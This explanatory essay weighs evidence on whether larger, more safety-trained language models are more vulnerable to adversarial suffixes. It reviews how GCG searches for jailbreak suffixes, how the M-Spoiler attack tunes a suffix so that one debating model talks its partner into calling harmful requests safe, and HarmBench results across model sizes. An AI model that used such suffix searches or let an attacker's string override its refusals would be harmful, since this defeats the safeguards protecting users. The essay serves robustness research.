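# Are larger, more strongly aligned language models more exposed to adversarial suffixes?

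## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in response to a prompt. An adversarial suffix is a short string that, when added to the end of a prompt, can push a model into giving answers its developers trained it not to give. Researchers usually find these strings by automated search. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, suggested that "larger models with stronger alignment mechanisms may be more susceptible to subtle adversarial ...". The reason they gave is that training has made such models too inclined to do whatever a prompt asks.

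Both parts of the sentence are hedged. The larger models "may be" more susceptible, and the excess of instruction following is "possibly" why. This is a conjecture that accompanies a table comparing five models. The study's main question is whether an attacker who knows one member of a group of debating language models can sway the group's verdict. The conjecture is still interesting because, if it is right, a larger model with more alignment training is easier to attack in at least one way.

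### Model size and alignment training

The size of a language model usually means its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A "7B" model has 7 billion parameters and a "70B" model has 70 billion. Much of the evidence on size concerns Llama 2 Chat, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023 at 7B, 13B and 70B. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that every size was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training took about 1.7 million hours of processor time for the 70B model and about 184,000 for the 7B model. The larger model also had more knowledge, scoring 68.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before any chat training, while the 7B model scored 45.3.

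Making a model larger does not by itself make it do what its users ask. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, teaches a model only to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a 405B base model that was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Alignment training turns a base model into an assistant, and it can matter more than size for this purpose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on human feedback, people preferred the answers of a tuned 1.3B model to those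 of the untuned 175B one.

Instruction tuning normally comes first, though the details vary by developer. People write prompts and good answers to them, and developers train the model to reproduce the answers. Touvron and colleagues found that results improved when they set aside millions of poorer examples, and they stopped after collecting 27,540 of their own.

Preference optimisation follows. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one; Meta collected more than a million such comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Its training minimises

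$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that its answers earn high scores. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, though, and if training pushes too hard against it, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. That is over-optimisation.

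A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) notes that Qwen2 7B Instruct was trained on preferences this way, while Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used both models in their study and tuned their suffixes on Qwen2 by default.

Safety training uses the same methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists refusal as a target distinct from general alignment with preferences, and Meta's practice fits that description. Its team collected safe answers to hostile prompts for instruction tuning, then gathered comparisons in which annotators chose the safer of two answers. Newer models also go through reinforcement learning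 with verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as improving performance on tasks where a program can check the answer. A model can therefore have extensive training after pretraining without much training in refusal.

Following instructions and refusing harmful ones are separate goals that sometimes conflict. For example, a model asked to write a scam email can't both comply and refuse. Touvron and colleagues built separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model struggled to serve both goals. Each model was better at picking the answer people preferred in its own type of comparison. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked that answer 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model picked it 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

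Both goals are nevertheless trained into the same parameters, and more training towards one can cause errors on the other. Meta's team trained six variants of Llama 2 with between 0% and 100% of its safety data, keeping the helpfulness data constant. As the amount of safety data increased, safety scores rose steeply and average helpfulness scores stayed level, but the models also refused more harmless requests. This was especially true on a set of 210 prompts that only sounded alarming (one asks for a recipe for "Christmas Crack"). Another difficulty, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, is that a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. The developer's rules, the user's request and an attacker's string all arrive as one sequence of tokens.

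### Adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix leaves the user's request as it is and adds tokens after it. The standard way of finding one comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, who turned the hunt into an optimisation problem. Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $y$ for a target output, meaning the text the attacker hopes to get. In a jailbreak, where the attacker wants a model to comply with a request it learned to refuse, $y$ is the opening of a compliant answer, since a model that has begun to comply usually carries on. In the study by Liu and colleagues it was typically a wrong verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. The attacker then looks for

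$$\min_{s}\; -\log p(y \mid x, s)$$

The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The negative logarithm of this probability gets smaller as the probability rises. It is 0 when the target is certain, about 0.7 when the chance is one in two, and about 6.9 when the chance is one in a thousand. Minimising it makes the target as likely as possible.

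An attacker can't test every possible suffix, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{45}$ suffixes of only ten tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method that Zou and colleagues introduced, narrows the search with the model's gradients, which estimate how much the loss would change if one token were replaced by another. At each step, GCG uses these estimates to shortlist promising single-token swaps, measures the true loss for a random sample of them, and keeps the best. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish. *SALSA* (2026) describes more recent work that trains generative models to produce attacks, so the attacker doesn't need a long search for every prompt.

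Computing gradients requires access to a model's parameters. In a direct attack, an attacker with that access tunes a suffix on the target model itself. An attacker without it can use a transferred attack, tuning the suffix on another model and then trying it on the target. A direct attack tests how well a model withstands someone with full access. The success of a transferred attack also depends on how similar the two models are, which complicates comparisons between targets, since a suffix may fail on a vulnerable model because the attacker tuned it on a very different one.

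### Attack success rates

Researchers usually measure attacks by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted, according to a stated rule. The judge, which applies the rule, may be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. Zou and colleagues used two rules in one paper. In one test a model had to print an exact string, and in the other it only had to make a reasonable attempt at a harmful task.

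An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model complied before any suffix was added, how many attempts the tester made per request, and what the judge counted as a success. Suppose a tester tries suffixes on 100 harmful requests and reports an ASR of 40% for a 7B model and 60% for a 70B model. Any of these three details could make the larger model the less exposed one. First, the 7B model may have complied with 5 of the requests without a suffix and the 70B model with 45, so the suffixes added 35 successes on the small model and only 15 on the large one. Second, both models may have refused everything without a suffix, but the tester made one attempt per request on the 7B model and ten on the 70B. Ten independent tries with a 9% chance each succeed at least once about 61% of the time, so the large model would be much harder to break on any single try.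 Third, the judge may count every reply without a stock refusal as a success. If half of the 70B model's 60 successes open agreeably but contain nothing harmful, its real rate is 30%, which is lower than the small model's if all 40 of those are genuine.

Published work has all of these problems. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticized a comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat in which a rival method scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The rival method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time. In their own test on Llama 2 7B Chat, they gave the model each plain harmful request 50 times, with highly random sampling and no suffix, and counted at least one success on 83% of the requests.

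Judges' mistakes also distort the ASR, in a way that is harder to notice. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected ASR is $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that is right on 80% of answers from each. The measured ASRs are 60% and 46%, only because $t$ and $f$ differ between the two systems. The ASR also depends on how the model behaves before the attack. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) reports a jailbreak rate of 92.88% for a Qwen model before any suffix is added, so a high ASR on that model would be almost no evidence that suffixes have an effect.

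### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence by Liu and colleagues makes three claims, about model size, the strength of alignment training, and cause. Either size or alignment strength could affect vulnerability to adversarial suffixes without the other doing so, and the proposed cause is relevant only if at least one of them has an effect.

To show that larger models are more exposed, a researcher needs models of several sizes with the same training, equal attacker effort against each, a judge that errs equally on all of them, and a record of how each behaved before the attack. Models with the same training are hard to find, and even the Llama 2 Chat models meet this requirement only roughly. Touvron and colleagues used only the 70B model to generate and rank candidate answers, then trained the smaller models on the top-ranked ones, so the 7B chat model was partly trained to imitate the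 70B one.

Testing the claim about alignment strength requires models of the same size that differ only in their alignment training. Meta built such a series of six variants by varying the amount of safety data, but it scored them with its own reward models, not with suffix attacks. A researcher would also have to define "stronger alignment". It could mean, for example, refusing more reliably or following instructions more closely, and a model may improve at one while getting worse at the other. Because the quoted words refer to larger models *with* stronger alignment, the claim could also mean that size and alignment increase exposure only in combination. Testing that reading requires weakly and strongly aligned versions of both small and large models.

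The claim about cause is the hardest to test. Even if suffixes work more often against models that follow instructions well, those models also tend to be newer and better trained in other respects, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence of cause. An experimenter would have to strengthen instruction following while holding size and safety training fixed, and find that the ASR rises. "Over-optimisation" is a stronger claim. It implies that, past some point, further training on instructions makes a model worse at what its developers wanted, for instance by making it treat an attacker's string as part of the user's request.

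The word "subtle" could mean short, hard to notice or natural-sounding. The suffixes that Liu and colleagues tested were short, starting from 10, 20 or 30 tokens, and the longer ones generally worked better. They were also easy to detect by perplexity, a score that is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The team found that harmful prompts without a suffix scored between about 5.6 and 320, while most prompts with GCG-based suffixes scored above 6,000, so a simple filter catches them. Prompts from AutoDAN, an attack method that produces more fluent text, scored between 12 and 270 and passed the filter. The comparison of model sizes used GCG-based suffixes, which are "subtle" only in the sense of short. This limits the claim's scope, because the kind of suffix can change the result. *GAS-Leak-LLM* found that meaningful suffixes worked better than meaningless ones, and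 by a wider margin on Llama.

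## The multi-agent experiment in which the claim was made

In Liu and colleagues' basic test, two models discuss a request from AdvBench and decide whether it is "harmful" or "safe". AdvBench is a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG, so "safe" is always the wrong answer. In the comparison of model sizes, the attacker had full access to one model, Qwen2 7B, and no access to its partner, a Llama model with between 7B and 70B parameters.

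Each model gives a verdict with a reason of no more than 15 words. It then reads the other model's answer and gives an updated verdict, with instructions to use the other opinion as advice, keep its own verdict if it thinks it is right, and otherwise adjust. Llama 3 70B judges whether the two models agreed and on what, and Liu and colleagues spot-checked its judgements. The attack succeeds only if both models finish on "safe". Without a suffix, Qwen2 and its partner never both finished on "safe" when the partner was Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B.

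### How M-Spoiler finds a suffix

The simplest attack uses GCG to find a suffix that makes Qwen2 call a harmful request safe. This often isn't enough, because the partner objects and Qwen2 changes its verdict. M-Spoiler, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, anticipates the objection. During the search, a second copy of Qwen2 plays a stubborn partner, with instructions to insist that the request is harmful, and a third copy picks the most stubborn of its replies. The search favours suffixes that keep the first copy on "safe" through both rounds of the discussion. It minimises a weighted average of the losses from the two rounds,

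$$\frac{L_1 + 0.6\,L_2}{1.6}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the negative log probabilities of the answer the attacker wants in each round. The first round makes up 62.5% of the total. The reason for this weighting is that a model that doesn't start with the wrong verdict is unlikely to reach it later.

The search does not use the real partner, since even the stubborn partner in the search is a copy of Qwen2. The suffix is therefore a direct attack on Qwen2 and, at most, a transferred attack on the Llama model.

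### The results by model size

The test used 48 AdvBench requests and three random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run). These are the attack success rates in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Partner of Qwen2 7B | Plain GCG | M-Spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.69 ± 0.98 | 57.63 ± 5.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.72 ± 3.15 | 51.38 ± 3.15 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.97 ± 1.17 | 60.41 ± 1.17 |
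| Llama 3 8B | 72.91 ± 5.89 | 96.52 ± 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.08 ± 1.82 | 89.58 ± 1.82 |

The experiment allows four comparisons between the smallest and largest model of a family, two for each attack. The ASR rises with size in three of them and falls in the fourth, Llama 3 under M-Spoiler. Only Llama 2 under plain GCG has a steady and sizeable rise, of about 15 percentage points. Under M-Spoiler, the stronger attack, the difference between Llama 2 7B and 70B shrinks to 3 points, and the 13B model has a lower ASR than both.

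The model's generation makes far more difference than its size. Under GCG, the attack success rate is 32 points higher with Llama 3 8B than with Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times as large. If "stronger alignment mechanisms" refers to this gap between generations, the evidence for it comes from comparing two model families that differ in pretraining as well as alignment training.

Three runs of 48 requests make 144 trials per cell, and every percentage in the table matches a whole number of successes out of 144. The paper has no significance test for these differences, so what follows is a new calculation from its percentages. A two-proportion test divides the difference between two success rates by the variation that chance alone would produce:

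$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{2\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})/144}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates with the smaller and larger partner, and $\bar{p}$ is their average. If size made no difference, $z$ would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in twenty.

| Comparison | Successes, smallest partner | Successes, largest partner | Difference (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
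| Llama 2, GCG | 37 | 59 | +15.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3, GCG | 105 | 111 | +4.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2, M-Spoiler | 83 | 87 | +2.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3, M-Spoiler | 139 | 129 | −6.9 | −2.3 |

By this test, one rise and one fall are significant, and chance could easily produce the other two differences. But the significant results are less secure than they look, because the test assumes 144 independent trials. The same 48 requests appear three times each, and a request that succeeds against the models once will probably succeed again. In the extreme case, where all three runs on a request always have the same outcome, there are really only 48 trials, and the two larger values of $z$ shrink to 1.6 and −1.3, neither of which is significant. A test that compared the partners request by request might detect smaller differences, since they all faced the same requests, but it would require the individual results,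 not just the totals.

The printed standard deviations are also suspect. For each of the three larger partners, the deviation is identical under both attacks: 3.15, 1.17 and 1.82. This is very unlikely to happen by chance. The deviations are also impossible if each run had 48 requests. For example, no three runs can average 37 successes out of 48 with a deviation of 1.82 points, under either of the usual formulas. The deviations for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are possible. Someone most likely made a mistake in preparing the table. The averages may still be right, but the deviations can't be used to judge how much the results for the larger models varied.

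### What the experiment measured

Every partner faced suffixes from the same search on Qwen2, so the comparison is fair in that the attacker didn't work harder against some sizes than others. But this also means that nobody attacked the larger models directly. An experiment on whether 70B models are more exposed would normally tune suffixes on a 70B model. The benchmark HarmBench tuned suffixes on the same three Llama 2 models and found no consistent trend with size.

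The task also tested classification rather than refusal. A model that wrongly calls a request safe might still refuse to carry it out, and safety training mostly targets the refusal. The judge is instructed to count stock refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", as verdicts of "harmful", so a partner that declines to discuss the request counts as having resisted the attack. If Llama 2 7B declines more often than Llama 2 70B, its ASR would be lower for a reason that has little to do with adversarial suffixes. Liu and colleagues do not report how often each partner declined, and they give no results without a suffix for the 13B and 70B partners.

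The experiment also did not measure the strength of alignment or how well any of the models follow instructions. The Llama 2 partners differ in size but went through broadly the same alignment training, so a difference between them is at best evidence about size. The paper includes no experiment that tests the explanation in terms of instruction following.

The size comparison also left out AutoDAN's fluent prompts, which fit the word "subtle" better than GCG's easily filtered suffixes. AutoDAN's prompts were effective with small partners, reaching 52.25% with Llama 2 7B and 91.66% with Llama 3 8B.

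The attack's success also depends on how the discussion is organised. Liu and colleagues repeated the attack in CAMEL AI, a framework in which the models communicate in a more complex pattern. M-Spoiler's ASR with Llama 3 8B was 67.7% there, compared with 96.52% in the original setup. This 29-point difference, with the same two models, is about twice the largest difference between model sizes within a family.

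### The suffix or Qwen2's argument?

Both models have to finish on "safe", so the success rate is a product of two probabilities:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{Qwen2 safe}) \times P(\text{partner safe} \mid \text{Qwen2 safe})$$

It could rise with the partner's size for at least three reasons. The suffix might mislead larger partners directly, as the claim describes. Larger partners might also accept Qwen2's mistaken argument more readily, or be worse at getting Qwen2 to correct itself. The published results for the 13B and 70B partners contain only the product, so they don't show which of these reasons apply.

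A sample conversation in the paper illustrates the second one, using a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity. Under the influence of an M-Spoiler suffix, Qwen2 labels the request safe on the grounds that it is meant humorously. The partner correctly labels it harmful because identity theft is illegal. Qwen2 repeats its argument, and the partner switches to "safe", citing the reviewers' agreement about the humour. This is a single example chosen by Liu and colleagues, printed beside a conversation with a plain GCG suffix in which Qwen2 starts with "safe" and the partner persuades it to switch to "harmful".

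The paper does not state explicitly whether the partner reads the suffix. If the partner doesn't, the suffix can affect it only through what Qwen2 writes, and the experiment doesn't test the partner's own exposure to suffixes. But the paper's formula for attacking a whole group adds up every member's loss on the request with the suffix attached, which implies that all of them read it. The sample conversations also place a single prompt, suffix included, above both models' answers.

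Suppose, then, that the partner does read it. Another experiment in the paper suggests that, at least for Llama 3 8B, the suffix does little without Qwen2's help. Liu and colleagues kept one copy of Qwen2 and added more and more copies of Llama 3 8B, with a majority vote deciding the outcome in groups of three or more. GCG's success rate fell steadily:

| Copies of Llama 3 8B alongside one Qwen2 | ASR under GCG (%) |
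|---|---|
| 1 | 72.91 |
| 2 | 54.86 |
| 3 | 39.58 |
| 5 | 30.55 |
| 10 | 14.58 |
| 20 | 9.82 |
| 50 | 8.23 |
| 100 | 6.24 |

If the suffix alone had caused the 73% in the first row, it would have to mislead a copy of Llama 3 in at least 73% of trials. To reach that average, it would have to mislead a copy more often than not on at least 46% of requests. (If it did so on a share $s$ of requests, the average could be at most $s + 0.5(1-s)$, which reaches 0.73 when $s$ is 0.46.) On those requests, a large group of copies would usually vote "safe", but the actual figure with 100 copies was about 6%. Qwen2's influence on its partner better explains most of the 73%, because one Qwen2 can influence a single partner far more easily than it can influence a hundred. The experiment, which involved only the 8B model, can't rule out that the suffix makes Llama 3 easier to persuade without changing its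 verdict by itself.

In a related test, the suffixes were tuned on Llama 2 7B, and Llama 2 made up a third of the group at every size. As the group grew from 3 agents to 15, GCG's success rate rose from 52.5% to 57.5%, and M-Spoiler's rose from 57.5% to 72.5%. So a larger group isn't safer in itself. The steep fall above happened because the one model the attacker had tuned the suffix on made up a smaller share of the group.

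Liu and colleagues also tested suffixes tuned on Qwen2 against two pairs that did not include Qwen2. GCG's success rate was 0% for both Llama 3 with Vicuna and Llama 3 with Guanaco, while M-Spoiler's was 4.16% for the first pair and 6.25% for the second. These low rates are weak evidence that the suffix has almost no effect on Llama 3 alone, because the attack would probably have failed even if the suffix had completely misled Llama 3. Vicuna and Guanaco resisted in nearly every pairing in the study, and a discussion between Qwen2 and either of them ended on "safe" less than 7% of the time under GCG.

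Two simple experiments, each run on partners from 7B to 70B, would show whether any trend with size comes from the suffix or from the discussion. One would give the suffix to the partner alone, and the other would give the partner Qwen2's argument without the suffix.

### How readily models give way to each other

Research on conformity, a model's tendency to abandon its own answer for its peers' answer, makes Qwen2's influence a plausible explanation. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) used a setup close to the one in the M-Spoiler study. A model labels a text, reads a dissenting label and explanation from one other model, then labels the text again. They measured how far the probability of choosing the peer's label moved, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model always switches). Most pairs of large models scored above 0.5.

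A model that answers consistently on its own can still be swayed by a peer. Gemma 27B, a Google model, gave the same label in all ten attempts on 99.95% of the texts in a sarcasm test, yet its average score for switching on that test was 0.89. The Llama partners' perfect record without a suffix therefore gives little reason to expect them to resist a mistaken peer. Laustsen and colleagues also found that the result depended more on the listening model than on the arguing one, so large differences between Qwen2's partners are to be expected even if Qwen2 behaves the same way with each.

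The argument doesn't have to be good to persuade another model. In the M-Spoiler study, ten people read 48 of the misleading responses, and almost none agreed with those that called harmful requests safe. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested what makes one model's message persuasive to another. Messages succeeded 46.3% of the time without the persuading model's reasoning and 65.8% with it. But filling the same space with meaningless tokens worked about 62% of the time, and repeating the conclusion worked 70.9% of the time. If repetition works this well, Qwen2 may need to do little more than hold its position, which is what M-Spoiler trains the suffix to make it do.

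Mistakes may also spread more easily than corrections. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises a finding by Qu and colleagues that peers cause more harmful changes by agreeing on a wrong answer than useful changes by agreeing on a right one.

So conformity can explain why attacks on Qwen2 carry over to its partners, but not why they would carry over more to larger partners. Most studies of conformity find either that size has no clear effect or that larger models conform less. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models, from 3B to 72B, the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers. On questions they had answered correctly alone, the models conformed 13.3% of the time on average. Larger models conformed somewhat less, although the correlation (−0.47) wasn't statistically significant with only 12 models.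 Among models of 27B and above, conformity exceeded 20% in only 2 of 36 combinations of model and task. The researchers attribute the larger models' lower conformity to ability, since these models could solve more of the tasks and models conformed most on tasks they found hard.

Soffer and colleagues also cite an earlier paper, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025). On a set of difficult reasoning problems, Qwen2 7B answered independently of its peers 19.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% for Qwen2 72B. But large models can still conform often, as Llama 3 70B did in one of the paper's tests, conforming 69.9% of the time when six peers agreed and 32.6% when only three did.

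Studies of persuasion between pairs of models tend to support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models were easier to persuade, while the strength of the persuading model mattered less. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) compared Qwen 1.5 models of 1.8B, 4B, 7B and 14B, and found that the 7B model changed its views most and the 14B model was more resistant. Laustsen and colleagues found that size did not reliably predict which models would yield, and that small models could resist as well as large ones.

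These experiments don't contradict the M-Spoiler results, because none of them used adversarial suffixes and many used groups of peers or general-knowledge questions. But they make it unlikely that the rise for Llama 2 comes from a general tendency of larger models to conform. The rise is either specific to these pairings, due to another cause, such as differences in how often the partners declined to answer, or partly chance.

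Some of the switching may not be conformity. A model sometimes changes its answer when asked again, so *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) adds a control in which models reflect without input from a peer. The M-Spoiler study has no such control. A partner might also shift towards "safe" if it read the suffix a second time without input from Qwen2.

### Partners with less safety training

The paper's best support for the claim is its comparison of models of about the same size. Besides Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues paired Qwen2 with Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B and Guanaco 7B, whose developers put much less work into safety training than Meta did. GCG succeeded much less often against those three pairings. Its success rate was 6.63% with Vicuna, 15.27% with Mistral and 6.94% with Guanaco, compared with 25.69% with Llama 2 and 72.91% with Llama 3. M-Spoiler's success rates were also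 lower for those three pairings than for the two with Llama models.

The pattern doesn't depend on Qwen2. When the researchers tuned GCG suffixes on Mistral and paired it with the other models, the success rate was 52.08% with Llama 2 and 72.22% with Llama 3, but only 9.02% with Vicuna and 15.27% with Guanaco. Suffixes tuned on Vicuna or Guanaco also worked better with the two Llama partners than with the remaining less safety-trained ones. This version of Vicuna starts from the same pretrained Llama 2 7B model as Meta's chat version, so the two differ mainly in their later training. The attack succeeded more often with Meta's version, which had more safety training.

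This is a real regularity that fits the claim about alignment. It does not show that the suffix misled the Llama partners, however, and a second set of scores in the paper suggests a different account. In these "untargeted" scores, the attack succeeds whenever the pair fails to agree on the correct verdict, so a discussion that ends in disagreement counts too. Subtracting the ordinary ASR from the untargeted one gives the share of discussions that ended divided, and the remainder ended with both models on "harmful". This assumes that both scores come from comparable conversations. For GCG suffixes tuned on Qwen2, the rounded results are:

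| Partner of Qwen2 7B | Both "safe" (%) | Divided (%) | Both "harmful" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen2 7B | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73 | 17 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26 | 42 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 15 | 22 | 63 |
| Guanaco 7B | 7 | 33 | 60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 7 | 12 | 81 |

When Qwen2 was paired with another Qwen2, the suffix almost always made it answer "safe". With Vicuna, 81% of discussions ended with both models answering "harmful", so Vicuna must usually have resisted the suffix and brought Qwen2 back to the right answer. With Llama 3, Qwen2 mostly influenced its partner instead. The low success rates for the less safety-trained partners therefore reflect both how easily Qwen2 changed its answer in those pairings and how well the partners resisted the suffix. The untargeted scores don't cover the 13B and 70B partners, so the effect of model size can't be broken down in the same way.

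These models also differ in ways other than safety training. Suffixes transfer better between some models than others, for reasons unrelated to alignment. The less safety-trained partners may also be worse at following the discussion instructions, which ask each model to consider the other's opinion. A partner that simply repeated its first verdict would look very robust in this test. That would be a kind of instruction-following effect, since the models that follow instructions better would change their verdicts more often. But they would be following the researchers' request to reconsider, not the attacker's string, and only experiments that measure instruction following directly can distinguish these two explanations.

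The ordering of the partners also changes with the task. Liu and colleagues ran the same attack on movie reviews, trying to get the pair to call a positive review negative. GCG succeeded 97.91% of the time with both Mistral and Llama 3, and 91.66% of the time with Llama 2, although Mistral had been among the more resistant partners on harmful requests. Vicuna and Guanaco remained lower, at 66.66% and 58.33%. If the Llama models were too ready to follow instructions in general, they should also have been easier than Mistral to mislead about movie reviews, but they were not.

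## HarmBench: models from 7B to 70B under the same attacks

Before HarmBench, the best-known evidence on model size weighed against the claim by Liu and colleagues. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to get an AI assistant to say harmful things in conversation. The assistant ran on an Anthropic model with 2.7B, 13B or 52B parameters, and the workers didn't know which one. Over 38,961 attempts, larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The three other types of model, including plain language models, showed no trend with size.

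But the trend depends on the measure. It appeared in a preference model's harmlessness scores for the conversations, and reinforcement learning had trained the chat models to get high scores of this kind. The 52B chat model was trained with a 52B preference model and the 2.7B one with a 2.7B preference model, so the larger model may have had better training as well as more parameters. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size when the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Those ratings are also noisy, with agreement between raters of 0.32 on a sample of 1,000 conversations, where 1 is perfect. The attacks were ordinary conversation, with no adversarial suffixes.

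### How HarmBench works

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested the belief that larger models are harder to attack. It ran 18 attack methods, including GCG, against 33 models and defences under shared settings. The models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The text part of the benchmark has 400 harmful requests. Half are "standard", meaning short and self-contained like those in AdvBench. Another 100 are "contextual", and each comes with a passage to work from, such as a profile of a voter to target with a false story about election fraud. The last 100 ask for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or pages of a book.

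HarmBench judges answers to standard and contextual requests with a version of Llama 2 13B Chat trained for the task. The judge counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if, for example, the code it wrote has errors. Without this rule, comparisons between sizes could be misleading, because a small model could look safe just by being incompetent. The judge agreed with human labels on 94.5% of standard answers and 90.5% of contextual ones. Every model generated up to 512 tokens and always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling gave no model extra chances to fail.

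### The results by size

HarmBench includes three versions of GCG. The plain version tunes a separate suffix for each request on the target model. The multi-prompt version also works on the target model, but tunes one suffix for many requests. The transferred version tunes a suffix on four models at once: the 7B and 13B sizes of Llama 2 Chat and of Vicuna. Among the Llama 2 models, only the 70B one therefore faces a suffix tuned entirely on other models. These are the attack success rates in percent:

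| Model | GCG | Multi-prompt GCG | Transferred GCG | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32.5 | 21.2 | 19.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 30.0 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 37.5 | 10.8 | 22.1 | 2.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 24.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 67.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 59.2 | 52.5 | 38.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 14B Chat | 62.9 | 54.3 | 38.8 | 16.5 |
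| Qwen 72B Chat | no result | no result | 36.2 | 18.3 |

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that robustness does not depend on size within a model family, and that training data and methods matter far more. The table mostly supports this. Under plain GCG, the ASR of Vicuna 7B is 33 points higher than that of Llama 2 7B, while no two sizes of one family differ by more than 7.5 points. The largest effect of size, which contradicts their conclusion, is under multi-prompt GCG, where the ASR of Llama 2 70B is about half that of Llama 2 7B.

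The plain GCG results give the claim weak support. Six families have results for more than one size, and in all six the largest model tested has a higher ASR than the smallest, by between 0.8 and 5.0 points. If size made no difference, all six families would move in the same direction about one time in 32. But this pattern was found by looking through the table afterwards, and it doesn't hold for the other versions of the attack. From smallest to largest, the ASR rises in three of the six families under multi-prompt GCG and in two under transferred GCG. Five of the six comparisons under plain GCG also stop at 13B or 14B, and HarmBench's evidence on direct suffix attacks at the 70B scale comes from a single model.

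### Where the 70B model's extra successes come from

That model, Llama 2 70B Chat, gave in on 150 of the 400 requests under plain GCG, 20 more than the 7B model. This is the result in HarmBench that best fits the claim. The successes divide by type of request as follows:

| Type of request | Number of requests | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | 69 | 56 | 72 |
| Contextual | 100 | 58 | 58 | 68 |
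| Copyright | 100 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| All | 400 | 130 | 120 | 150 |

Seven of the 20 extra successes are copyright requests, which are judged on whether the output contains the protected text, not on whether the model tried to comply. A model can therefore fail this test only if it has memorised the text, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that smaller models can't reproduce it. The Qwen results support this. With no attack, the models reproduced protected text for 4% of the copyright requests at 7B, 10% at 14B and 26% at 72B.

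Copyright requests can also hide a fall in ASR as models get larger. Under transferred GCG, Qwen's ASR on standard requests falls from 48.4% at 7B to 46.0% at 14B and 36.6% at 72B, but its ASR on copyright requests rises from 2.1% to 17.0%, so its overall ASR is nearly flat across the three sizes.

Without the copyright requests, the 70B model complied with 140 of 300 requests and the 7B model with 127. The two-proportion test used earlier for the M-Spoiler results gives a $z$ of 1.1, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. For the contextual requests alone, $z$ is 1.5.

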